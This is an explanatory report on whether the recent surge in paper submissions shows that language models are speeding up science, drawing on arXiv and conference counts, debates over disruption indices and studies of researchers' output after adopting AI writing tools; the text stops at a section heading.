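# Whether rising paper counts show that AI is accelerating scientific progress

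## What paper counts measure and what scientific progress means

Scientists report their work mainly in papers, which set out a question, a method, the findings and the reasons for believing them. Databases record most papers with their authors and dates, so universities, funders and governments have long used paper counts as a rough measure of how much science someone produces. Language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can draft, edit, code and reason in words. They came into wide use with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and submissions to many journals and conferences have since risen steeply. Some forecasters expect AI to speed up science enormously, and the recent rise in paper counts can look to them like an early sign of this. Whether it is one depends on what paper counts measure and what would have to grow for science to be advancing faster.

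### From question to paper

Researchers usually start by reading what others have done, then settle on a question and design a study. They gather evidence by experiment, observation or calculation, analyse it, and test whether the finding holds up. Then they write the manuscript. In practice, they may start writing before the analysis is finished, or redesign the study halfway through. But finding something out and writing it up are separate tasks, and a tool can speed up one without speeding up the other.

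Many authors first post a manuscript as a preprint on a server such as arXiv, bioRxiv or SSRN. Moderators at arXiv check that a submission is on topic and of scholarly interest, but they do not vouch for its findings. Authors also send manuscripts to a journal or, in computer science, a conference, where editors ask other specialists to judge them in a process called peer review. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that peer review does not normally cover a paper's code, even though most of the science in computational research is in the code.

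Researchers use language models at all of these stages, though unevenly. In a 2025 survey reported in the publisher Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, 61% of respondents used AI to find and summarise new studies and 51% used it for literature reviews. Max Planck Society's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025) covers 6,215 researchers at two large German organisations, whose most common uses in June 2024 included testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, in which more than half had used AI in peer review, most often to write their review reports.

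The evidence is less settled on the middle stages of research, where most discovery happens. Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, surveyed 457 software engineering researchers in mid-2025. They found that use was concentrated in writing and early-stage work, and that people still did most of the methods and analysis. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a different pattern in *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Among 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026, the most common use was writing code to analyse data. Editing prose came second, and only a third of AI users had ever had a model draft prose. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than most social scientists.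 The two surveys also cover different fields, so they do not establish a trend, but they are evidence against the view that researchers use language models only for writing.

Anthropic's survey also shows that the apparent gain in productivity depends on which stage of research is counted. One in five respondents regularly used coding agents, tools that write and run analysis code on their own. Over the previous six months, they reported starting about 10% more empirical projects and posting about 75% more working papers (the social science equivalent of preprints) than colleagues in the same discipline and career stage, but they submitted no more papers to journals. The journal submissions may still have been to come, or early adopters may have been busier before they started using the tools.

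### Why progress has no unit

Output is the number of papers produced, whatever they contain. Substance is what a paper adds to knowledge, apart from how it is written. Scientific progress is growth in reliable knowledge that others can build on or use. Of the three, only output is easy to count.

Narayanan and Kapoor use plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move, to illustrate the difference between paper counts and progress. Earlier geologists explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of papers built on that explanation would have produced the advance that came with plate tectonics. Measured by paper counts, a busy decade of cooling-Earth geology would rank above the discovery that replaced it.

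Philosophers disagree about what the right unit of scientific progress would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* traces part of the difficulty to a view shared by Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn, that science does not grow simply by adding new truths to old ones. Later theories often contradict earlier ones. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* sets out four accounts of what improves when science makes progress.

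On the first account, science progresses when theories get closer to the truth. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, Thomson put electrons inside them, Rutherford added a nucleus and Bohr revised Rutherford's model. Each of these theories is strictly speaking false, yet each looks like an advance on the one before. Defenders of this account formalize it with a function Tr(T, C\*), which scores a theory T between 0 and 1 by how well it matches C\*, the complete truth about the world. Science progresses when a higher-scoring theory replaces a lower-scoring one. But the score depends on the language used to state the theories, so the same step can count as a gain in one language and a loss in another.

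Under the second account, progress depends on how many problems a theory solves and how important they are, as judged by the scientists working on them, even if the theory is false. Alexander Bird objects with the example of Nicole d'Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory explaining how the blood does this would solve a problem in d'Oresme's view, but it would not be progress. The third account, Bird's own, requires knowledge, so the new claim must be true, scientists must believe it, and evidence must justify the belief. The fourth puts understanding first, meaning the ability to explain and predict.

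The definition of progress given above is closest to Bird's, with usefulness added. Progress is hard to measure under any of the four accounts, because none of them supplies a quantity that anyone could add up across a drug trial, a proof and a theory of the continents.

So people who study science use indirect measures of progress. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) uses two of the most common, novelty and citations, and treats a contribution as creative only if it is both new and useful.

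| Stand-in | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | How often later papers refer to a paper | Work whose importance people recognise late, which Ding and colleagues discuss as "sleeping beauties" |
| Novelty scores | Unusual combinations of earlier work, or new phrases | Whether the new idea is any use |
| Disruption index | Whether later papers cite a paper without also citing its sources | Changes in citing habits; some plain breakthroughs |
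| Research productivity | Growth in an outcome, such as crop yields, relative to the number of researchers | Advances that do not move the chosen outcome |
| Solved problems | Open questions that somebody has answered | Questions nobody had thought to ask |

The alternatives to counting papers have substantial flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the disruption index does not rate the paper on AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. Citations take years to accumulate, which is a particular problem when judging AI's recent effects. Ding and colleagues use citations over both three years and ten, because short windows miss slow recognition, but a paper from 2023 will have no ten-year record until 2033. Paper counts are available at once, which is much of their appeal. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that this convenience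 is misleading, because the indicators that academic evaluation counts most easily are the ones that rise when researchers adopt AI.

### What a paper count is made of

A simple piece of bookkeeping shows what can move a paper count:

papers = results obtained × share written up × papers per written-up result

A result here is a finding from a completed piece of research, whether or not it is published. Suppose a field obtains 100 results in a year, and its researchers write up 60% of them, one paper each. The field produces 60 papers. If a new tool makes writing easier, and the researchers now write up 80% of their results and average 1.2 papers for each, the same 100 results yield 100 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 96 papers, an increase of 60% with no increase in results.

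The 60% starting point is realistic. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* follows up 169 studies that researchers had registered on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, by late 2017. At least four years later they had shared 61.5% of them. Other estimates vary widely:

- Scherer, Meerpohl and colleagues (2018), in *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts*, pooled 425 reports on 307,028 conference abstracts, mostly biomedical, and found that 37.3% led to a full publication.
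- *Non-dissemination in qualitative health research* puts the figure at 77% for 1,123 qualitative health studies.
- Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, tracked 221 survey experiments. The researchers had written up 80%, but only 48% had appeared in academic journals.

Some of that spread comes from counting different things, such as drafts, public postings or journal articles. Still, in most fields a sizeable amount of finished work seems never to have become a paper.

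If writing took less time and effort, a good part of this unpublished research could be published. Scherer, Ugarte-Gil and colleagues (2015) reviewed why biomedical conference results stay unpublished in *Authors report lack of time as main reason for unpublished research*, and found that lack of time was the most common reason, at about 30% of those authors gave. In a small study of a medical congress in Iran, *Annual International Geographic Medicine Congress Meetings in Shiraz, Iran*, 92% of the 91 abstracts that never became full papers were never submitted to a journal. Authors blamed lack of time for 29% of the 91 and weak English for 20%. A machine that drafts fluent English quickly could help with both. It would help less with the discouragement that Franco and colleagues found. Researchers in their study never wrote up 65% of the experiments with null results (those that failed to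 support the hypothesis), and most of those who explained why thought such results had no chance of publication.

Leaving null results unwritten does harm because other teams waste effort repeating the experiment, and if one of them gets a positive result by luck, nothing in the literature contradicts it. The 20 extra results that the field now writes up were previously known only to the people who obtained them. Publishing them can therefore add to the knowledge that others can use, though how much it adds depends on what the results are.

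The number of papers per result can also change, and did so long before language models. *Evaluation by Citation* cites a 1981 commentary in the journal *Science* which reported that papers were getting shorter and that scientists were publishing the same data more than once. The commentary used the term "least publishable unit" for a paper with just enough in it to get published. Splitting work into such papers is usually called salami slicing. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* (Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 191 randomised trials that led to 475 further papers within five years, or about three and a half papers per trial, counting the original report.

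Splitting a study into several papers is not always padding. Chau and colleagues defend the separate reports from RAPIDO, a rectal cancer trial, on survival, surgical complications, scan quality and patients' quality of life. They argue that each report answered a different question and named the parent trial. In the equation, these are several results with one paper each, whereas three papers that rework a single finding are one result with three papers. Both raise the paper count in the same way, so only someone who reads the papers can tell them apart.

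Scientific progress depends on what the results are, how valuable they are, whether they are true and whether anyone uses them. The equation includes none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of more than 400 papers from the COVID-19 pandemic that used AI to diagnose the disease. The review found that methodological flaws had kept every one of them from producing a clinically useful tool. The papers added to scientific output but contributed almost nothing towards a working diagnostic tool.

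### What a rise could mean

Suppose the number of papers again rises from 60 to 96, but we don't know why. Researchers might be producing more results. If they still write up the same share of their results and split them into papers the same way, 96 papers mean 160 results instead of 100. This is plausible, given how many researchers now use models to write their analysis code, and if the new results are as good as the old ones, science in that field has sped up. But the whole rise might instead come from papers becoming easier to write, as in the original example.

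The increase could easily have a mixture of causes. If results rise to 120, the share written up rises to two-thirds, and papers per written-up result rise to 1.2, the total is again 96. Science has then accelerated by 20%, while the number of papers has grown by 60%. The number of results could even have fallen. If there are 90 results, 80% are written up, and every three of those produce four papers, the total is still 96. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that a large increase in papers may itself slow science down. They compare pushing for more output to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. The toll booth is a bottleneck, a step that limits the overall pace even when other steps speed up.

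Paper counts can also understate progress. If researchers in a field obtain 120 results but write up only half of them because they would rather start the next study, they still publish 60 papers and the count doesn't change. Researchers might also put the time they save into larger studies and publish fewer, better papers. And a single paper can matter more than a thousand others, as the AlphaFold paper arguably did, but it adds only one to the count.

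## Paper totals and long-run measures of progress

### How fast submissions are growing

arXiv is the largest preprint server and has taken papers since 1991, so its counts show both the old rate of growth and the new one. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's figures for three Septembers: 9,869 submissions in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. In October 2026 arXiv began to cap how many papers one person may submit, and the total rose anyway. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts it at a record 42,152. October is a day longer than September, though, and the daily rate went up by only about 1%.

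Doubling times make it easier to compare periods of different lengths:

doubling time = years elapsed × ln 2 / ln(later count / earlier count)

The number of papers arXiv received in September grew by a factor of 2.08 between 2016 and 2024, or nearly 10% a year, a rate that doubles the count about every 7.5 years. Between 2024 and 2026 it grew by a factor of 1.96, or 40% a year, which cut the doubling time to about two years. Had growth continued at the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, about 15,600 fewer than it did.

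The old rate is not quite a prior trend (the direction a measure was already taking before language models spread), because ChatGPT came out almost two years before September 2024. If the models had already raised submissions a little by then, the true prior trend was slower and the break from it was larger. Three Septembers are also too few to date the change, but its scale is clear. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026) lists 2,980,812 papers from August 1991 to 12 March 2026, and at October's pace the server would receive another sixth of that number in a single year.

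AI conferences have grown faster still. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) rose 68%, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. A table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, which Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media, lists 55,972 for the 2027 conference. According to Zhou, that is more than the conference received in all its earlier years combined. The figure does not come from the organisers and, unlike the 2026 figure, may include papers that they will reject for breaking the format rules. Even if it were a third lower, it would still be almost double the 2026 figure.

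*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports over 24,000 papers for ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

AI conferences were growing quickly well before this. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a letter to the offices of two US senators, put the growth in submissions at tenfold since 2015. That is a doubling every three years, sustained for a decade. Set against the whole scientific literature, which Narayanan and Kapoor say grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, the figures look like this:

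| Series | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scientific papers | 1900–2015 | 500-fold | 12.8 years |
| arXiv, September counts | 2016–2024 | 2.08-fold | 7.5 years |
| AI conferences | 2015–2025 | 10-fold | 3.0 years |
| arXiv, September counts | 2024–2026 | 1.96-fold | 2.1 years |
| ICLR | 2025–2026 | 1.68-fold | 1.3 years |

Outside computing, the International Political Science Association reports in IPSA's *Historic Record* that it received more than 10,000 paper proposals for its 2027 congress, also a record. But a proposal takes far less work than a paper, so proposal counts are an even weaker sign of research done than paper counts.

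### What else moves a total

Language models are one of several possible causes of these rises. The simplest alternative is that more people now do research. Narayanan and Kapoor note that research spending by the seven biggest national funders rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021, and that the number of people who have authored a paper is growing even faster than the number of papers. So over the long run, totals rose mainly because there were more authors, and there is no sign that the average author was writing more.

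Boboris describes a sharp recent increase in submissions per author per month across open access repositories, which a growing workforce cannot explain.

However, the number of papers per author can rise without any increase in total papers if teams grow. Suppose ten researchers each write one paper alone, then start working in pairs, with everyone joining two papers. Each researcher now has two papers, but the total is still ten. At arXiv the total has also doubled, so larger teams are not the main explanation there.

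Popular fields such as AI also attract newcomers. The organisers of ICLR 2027 say that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could play a substantive role. They also attribute much of the recent rise, especially over the past year, to papers with no author qualified to review for the conference. At ICLR 2026 these made up about 20% of submissions, or roughly 3,900 papers. Total submissions rose by 7,922 that year, so even if there had been no such papers in 2025, they would explain at most about half of the increase. The rest must have come from papers with at least one qualified author.

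Conferences count the same paper again whenever its authors resubmit it. ICLR accepted 5,357 of its 19,525 submissions in 2026, and many of the others presumably went to another conference within months. If researchers write N new papers for each round of conferences, the conferences accept a share a of what they receive, and authors resubmit a share r of the rest, the number of submissions settles at

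S = N / (1 − r(1 − a))

With an acceptance rate of 27%, total submissions (S) are 1.57 times the number of new papers (N) if authors resubmit half of their rejected papers, and 2.40 times if they resubmit 80%. That change in resubmission would raise submissions by about half even if nobody wrote any more papers. arXiv counts are less affected because authors normally post a revision as a new version of the same paper.

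Recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic may have raised totals for a year or two after laboratories reopened, but it is a poor explanation for a doubling between 2024 and 2026.

Publication incentives are a more serious explanation. Universities often expect a certain number of papers before they hire or promote someone. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Nobel-winning physicist Peter Higgs, who said modern academia would have found him too unproductive to employ. This pressure existed long before 2024, so it cannot explain a sudden jump on its own, but it makes researchers who save time with AI more likely to spend that time on more papers. The ICLR organisers describe this happening among both established researchers and newcomers as jobs become harder to get.

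We can't tell from the total how much each cause contributed, just as we couldn't from the rise from 60 papers to 96 in the earlier example. arXiv's count may also have risen because people who once sent their work only to journals now post it there too. The timing and the rise in papers per author make AI a likely cause of much of the growth, and Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive it. But this evidence doesn't show whether the extra papers contain extra results.

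### The production-progress paradox

Paper counts grew for more than a century before language models existed, so there is a long record of what happened to progress as output grew. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure, and they call this the production-progress paradox. Their five lines of evidence vary in strength.

Two of them use Nobel prizes. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones in physics, chemistry and medicine. We might expect the best discoveries to improve as the scientific workforce grows, so this is some evidence against acceleration. But only a few prizes are given each year however many discoveries deserve one, so a comparison of the winners could easily miss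 even a tripling in the number of prize-worthy discoveries.

The writer Matt Clancy found that in 1970, about 90% of prize-winning discoveries had appeared in the preceding 20 years. By 2015, only 50% had. Narayanan and Kapoor take this to mean either that great discoveries are arriving more slowly or that scientists take longer to recognise them. But a faster supply of deserving discoveries could also explain the fall, because the number of prizes is fixed and discoveries would have to wait longer to win one. The fall is therefore much weaker evidence of a slowdown than it first appears.

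Staša Milojević counted the unique phrases in the titles of scientific papers, reasoning that new ideas tend to bring new terms. The count rose until the early 2000s and then stagnated. This measure doesn't depend on prize committees or citations, so it is a useful check on measures that do. It would miss new ideas that scientists express in old words.

The other two lines of evidence, on research productivity and on disruptiveness, are the ones that researchers cite most, and they need more explanation.

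### Research productivity

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues avoid counting papers at all. They take an outcome that people care about and divide its growth by the research effort behind it:

growth rate of the outcome = research productivity × number of researchers

If an outcome grows by 2% a year with 100 researchers and still grows by 2% a year with 400, each researcher now contributes a quarter as much. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in the economy as a whole and in agriculture (measured by crop yields), medicine (measured by life expectancy) and computer chips. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

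The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. By that measure, doubling the number of transistors on a chip is the same amount of progress whether it adds a few thousand or a billion. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, productivity per researcher would be soaring. Economists have good reason to use percentages, since they measure growth in living standards that way, but no fact about science requires that choice.

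Falling research productivity is also compatible with steady progress. Chips improved at about the same percentage rate for decades, while the research effort needed to sustain that rate grew. So the finding is evidence that progress did not grow in line with effort, which is a weaker claim than that science slowed down. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, calling the decline relative to inputs very clear and the aggregate trend less clear.

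### The dispute over disruptiveness

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become steadily less disruptive. They analysed about 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents. The news article *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* notes that their claim reached Congressional hearings and speeches by White House officials.

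Park and colleagues used the consolidation-disruption index, or CD index. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, describe the idea behind it. If later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on, the paper seems to have broken away from the past. If they cite it together with its own references, it seems to have consolidated earlier work. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, write the index as

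CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Researchers usually count citations over five years. The score runs from −1 to +1.

Suppose 10 later papers cite only the paper in question, 5 cite it along with one of its references, and 35 cite only its references. The score is (10 − 5) / 50 = 0.1. That is a high score, since the average paper gets 0.04 and the average Nobel-winning paper 0.13.

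One objection is that the index falls as the literature grows. In the example, suppose the number of papers that cite only the references rises from 35 to 85 because more papers are published and each has a longer reference list. The score drops to 0.05, although later authors treat the paper exactly as before. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that such growth systematically lowers the index. This matters especially for the paradox, because a measure of progress that falls whenever output rises will always show the two diverging. Park and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, and wrote that changes in citation practices were unlikely to be behind the trend, in a passage quoted by Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*.

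Holst and colleagues pointed out that when a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 of these top-scoring papers from the histograms in the 2023 study, though they remained in the averages. Their share of all papers shrank over time. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents became much smaller. They then looked up 100 papers that a database had recorded as having no references and found that 93 had them. In their view, the decline mostly reflected improvements in record-keeping.

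Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied using the critics' methods. They took the critics' dataset, left out every paper without references, and still found that the average paper's disruptiveness score fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, while team size rose by about 28 points on the same kind of scale. When they added the critics' statistical control for missing references to their own original data, the score still fell by 0.082, or about nine tenths of the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

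In their reply, Park and colleagues also identified problems in the critics' data. About 20% of the works they could match were not research, and the entries without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 50 *Dr. Seuss* and *Curious George* books. They found 48 of the critics' 100 sampled papers in the database they had used in 2023, which properly recorded the references for 45 of them. They defended keeping genuine papers that have no references, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on the invention of holography.

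To account for the growth of the literature, they tried a version of the index that drops R. In the example above, this version gives (10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33 both before and after the literature grows. They compared real citations with randomly shuffled ones, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. On this version of the index, the real scores declined over time while the shuffled scores stayed flat, which citation inflation alone can't easily explain.

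*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The critics had softened their title since the 2024 preprint, which called dataset artefacts the hidden drivers of the decline. The published title, as listed by their university, VUB, says that these artefacts "can partially drive" it.

The reply seems right that missing references do not explain the whole decline, but the size of the decline is much less certain. Most papers score close to zero, so a small change in score moves a paper far up or down the rankings, and percentile figures make the decline look dramatic.

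Park and colleagues also point to nearly 100 other studies that found declining disruptiveness. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such work, includes a study of 463,000 physics papers that found a decline starting around 1960. Many of these studies apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases, so they are far from 100 independent tests. The text-based measures among them are stronger evidence because they do not use citations. A few studies found disruptiveness rising in young or fast-moving fields, including AI, which would be odd if the decline were purely mechanical.

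Even if the decline is real, it is a decline in an average, which can fall while the number of breakthroughs stays the same. If 10 papers in 100 are disruptive and later 10 in 1,000 are, the share has fallen by 90% but the number has not changed. This is dilution, a fall in the average substance of papers as their number rises. Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the 2023 study this way, with the number of breakthroughs roughly constant while the number of papers multiplied.

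### Harder problems or wasted effort

Paper counts may have risen while progress stayed steady because scientists answered the easy questions first, and each further advance takes more people, equipment and papers. On this view, nothing has gone wrong with science, and progress would have slowed without the extra papers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains at most part of the slowdown within fields. They cite the writer Adam Mastroianni, who collected examples of people declaring a field nearly finished just before a revolution, as happened in physics in the 1890s. They add that better tools bring harder questions within reach, and that new fields, such as genetics and computer science, keep supplying easy ones.

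The 1890s example shows that people are bad at predicting when a field will run out of discoveries, but it does not show that discoveries in physics take no more effort today than they did then. The record on chips suggests that the effort required can rise steeply even while a field is thriving. The argument from new fields is stronger. Bloom and colleagues followed outcomes that already existed, so a science whose best people were moving into new areas could look worse on their measure than it was.

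Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how scientists work. Researchers can read only so many papers, so new ideas are harder to notice as the number of papers grows, and career pressure pushes researchers toward safe projects that reliably produce a paper. They cite work by Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues, who found that biomedical researchers increasingly concentrate on molecules already known to be important. If this is the main cause, some of the growth in papers was slowing progress.

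The two explanations imply different effects of AI. If problems have become harder, tools that help researchers obtain more results should speed up science, even if each result counts for less than it once did. If the trouble is crowding and bad incentives, more papers could make things worse. The long-run measures cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

On either explanation, the number of papers per unit of progress has changed over time, so even before AI, forecasters had little reason to treat growth in papers as a sign of faster progress. The literature grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and none of these measures shows progress growing nearly that much. The measures are crude and could have missed a modest acceleration, but they would probably have detected a 500-fold one. A two-year doubling time at arXiv is a sharp break from that history and clearly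 reflects a change in how researchers produce papers. It would be good evidence of faster science only if forecasters had reason to think that papers track progress more closely now than they did in the twentieth century. Papers now take less effort to write, which is a reason to expect them to track progress less closely.

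## Studies of researchers before and after they adopt language models

Total paper counts can rise for many reasons besides AI. Following individual researchers is a more direct test, because if language models raise output, people who start using them should start to write more papers than similar people who don't. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024.

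### How the comparison works

Nobody keeps a record of when each researcher first used ChatGPT, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the text of abstracts. They took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model rewrite them. The two sets showed which words the model uses more often than people do. For any later abstract, they could then estimate α, the share of its sentences that a model had probably written or altered, by finding the mixture that fits best:

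word pattern = (1 − α) × human pattern + α × model pattern

They flagged an abstract as LLM-assisted if α was above 0.1, and counted an author as an adopter from the month of their first flagged preprint. They compared adopters with authors who had no flagged preprints by June 2024, assigning each of these authors a randomly chosen month as a stand-in adoption date.

The last step was to compare how output changed in the two groups. If adopters went from 2 papers a year to 3 while the others went from 2 to 2.2, output would have grown by a factor of 1.5 for adopters and 1.1 for the others, so the estimated gain would be 1.5 / 1.1 − 1, or 36%. The full calculation also adjusts for each author's usual output and for month-to-month changes that affect everyone. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the main AI fields, where the number of papers was growing rapidly anyway. They followed only researchers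 with at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, so the results do not cover newcomers.

| Estimated gain in output after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% or 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |
| All adopters, counting only abstracts with α above 0.5 | 20.1% | 15.8% | 42.5% |

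(The article and its supplement give different arXiv figures for Asian-named authors in Asia.)

These percentages are increases from a small base. The average author in the sample posted about two preprints in 2022, and in a simpler version of the model, adopters posted between 0.55 and 0.83 extra preprints a year. On arXiv, output rose after adoption in all 86 fields with at least 200 authors.

### Problems with the adoption date

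An author can only have a flagged preprint in a month when they post something, so authors tend to post more than usual in their adoption month. Kusumegi and colleagues left that month out of their averages, which solves part of this problem, but the months before it are also unusual.

Suppose a researcher always averages one paper a month, and a detector flags 15% of papers at random. The months before the first flagged paper contain no flagged papers, by definition, so they average only 0.85 papers. Later months can contain both flagged and unflagged papers, so they average one. Output seems to jump by 18%, although the researcher has changed nothing. The comparison group doesn't cancel this out, because researchers with no flagged papers stay at 0.85 throughout.

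Thomas Renault and two colleagues made this objection in *PNAS*. According to the abstract posted by Université Paris-Saclay, they got similar jumps with random flags, with neutral keywords and with data from before ChatGPT. They concluded that the dating rule alone creates spurious evidence of a gain.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the problem is real but argued that it is too small to explain their result. Renault's formula puts the false gain at −log(1 − p), where p is the share of papers the detector flags. Their detector flagged 14.7% of papers, which implies a false gain of about 17%, a sizeable part of the published gains but not all of them. They ran their original method with papers flagged at random at the same 14.7% rate, and the real detector still showed about 13% more output than the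 random flags. They consider 13% an underestimate, because both methods flag prolific authors, so the random flags pick out many real adopters.

They also tried designs that avoid the problem. In one, they compared the output of authors with flagged preprints in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% for authors with abstracts above the stricter 0.5 threshold. The same test on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. However, this design has no comparison group, so it would also pick up any general rise in submissions.

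Another design used a comparison group that included authors who adopted language models later. Output in their early months is low for the same artificial reason as in the adopters' early months, so the false gain cancels out, leaving a gain of about 7%. Kusumegi and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because some of the comparison authors went on to use language models. Two other designs, which do not depend on comparing output before and after a first flagged paper in the same way, also showed a positive link.

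The published figures therefore seem inflated, as Renault and colleagues argue, but some gain seems to remain after correction, as Kusumegi and colleagues maintain. A gain of 7% to 25% is a better estimate than 36% to 60%. Kusumegi and colleagues now defend only the existence and direction of the link, not its size.

In the bottom row of the table, the gains shrink under the stricter threshold. Kusumegi and colleagues attributed this to lighter users, whom a strict threshold misses and leaves in the comparison group. The dispute suggests another explanation, because a strict threshold also flags fewer papers (5.4% in their reply), which cuts the false gain to about 6%. Both explanations could be partly true.

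### Who adopts, and who escapes detection

Even if we knew exactly when researchers adopted language models, we would still need to know why they did so then. Someone who has just won a grant, hired students or started looking for a job has reasons both to write more papers and to try a tool that speeds up writing. The statistical model accounts for lasting differences between authors, but not for changes like these.

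Some evidence suggests that researchers who use LLMs already differed from those who don't, but it is hard to interpret. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers 1.1 million papers and reports more LLM-modified text among first authors who post preprints more often. Prolific authors may be more inclined to use the tools, or the tools may have made them prolific. Kusumegi and colleagues state that they "do not provide causal identification".

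Random assignment would solve this, and it is feasible on a large scale. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran a randomised field experiment that delivered LLM feedback on more than 31,000 arXiv preprints. But they tested feedback, not drafting, and a similar experiment on drafting would be harder to run now that anyone can use a chatbot.

Researchers whose use of a model goes undetected probably bias the estimates in the other direction. Authors can escape detection if they heavily edit a model's text or use models only for code. If the models help them, they raise the comparison group's output and make the gain look smaller. Co-authorship adds another error, because everyone on a flagged preprint counts as an adopter even if only one of them used a model. Kusumegi and colleagues checked this on bioRxiv, where many papers list each author's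 contributions, and found a similar pattern when they counted only people who had helped write the manuscript.

### Peer-reviewed articles

Preprints are easy to post, so a rise in preprints might consist of work that no journal would accept. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) counts peer-reviewed journal articles instead. Its October 2026 revision follows 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025.

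The study started with 65 words that earlier research had linked to AI writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and kept the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. It classed authors as AI-assisted if these words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts after 2022 than before. It paired each AI-assisted author with one outside the group who had a similar publication record, career length, field and language background.

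AI-assisted authors published more articles than the authors they were paired with, by 19% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 72% in 2025. The average author had published 0.64 articles in 2022, so a 72% gain is a little under half an article a year.

This design has a similar weakness, even though it doesn't depend on the date of an author's first flagged paper. Authors who publish more articles after 2022 have more chances to use one of the marker words and be classified as adopters. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate their estimates. The 2025 gain fell to 52% when they classified authors by their single-authored articles alone, though this test has a milder form of the same weakness. The 19% gain in 2023 also looks early, since authors had finished many of that year's articles before ChatGPT came out. Filimonovic and colleagues suggest that authors may have used it for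 late revisions, but we'd also expect an early gain if the classification favours authors who publish more.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, found a weaker link in biomedicine. They analysed the full text of over two million papers and measured the share of sentences written with AI, without assigning adoption dates. When they compared the same authors before and after ChatGPT, a rise of ten percentage points in AI text was associated with about a quarter of a paper more for first authors and a third of a paper more for corresponding authors. Average output in their sample fell slightly, perhaps because the pandemic's boost to publishing had ended. Adopters' output can therefore rise relative to other researchers' even while average output falls.

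### What larger gains for non-native speakers suggest

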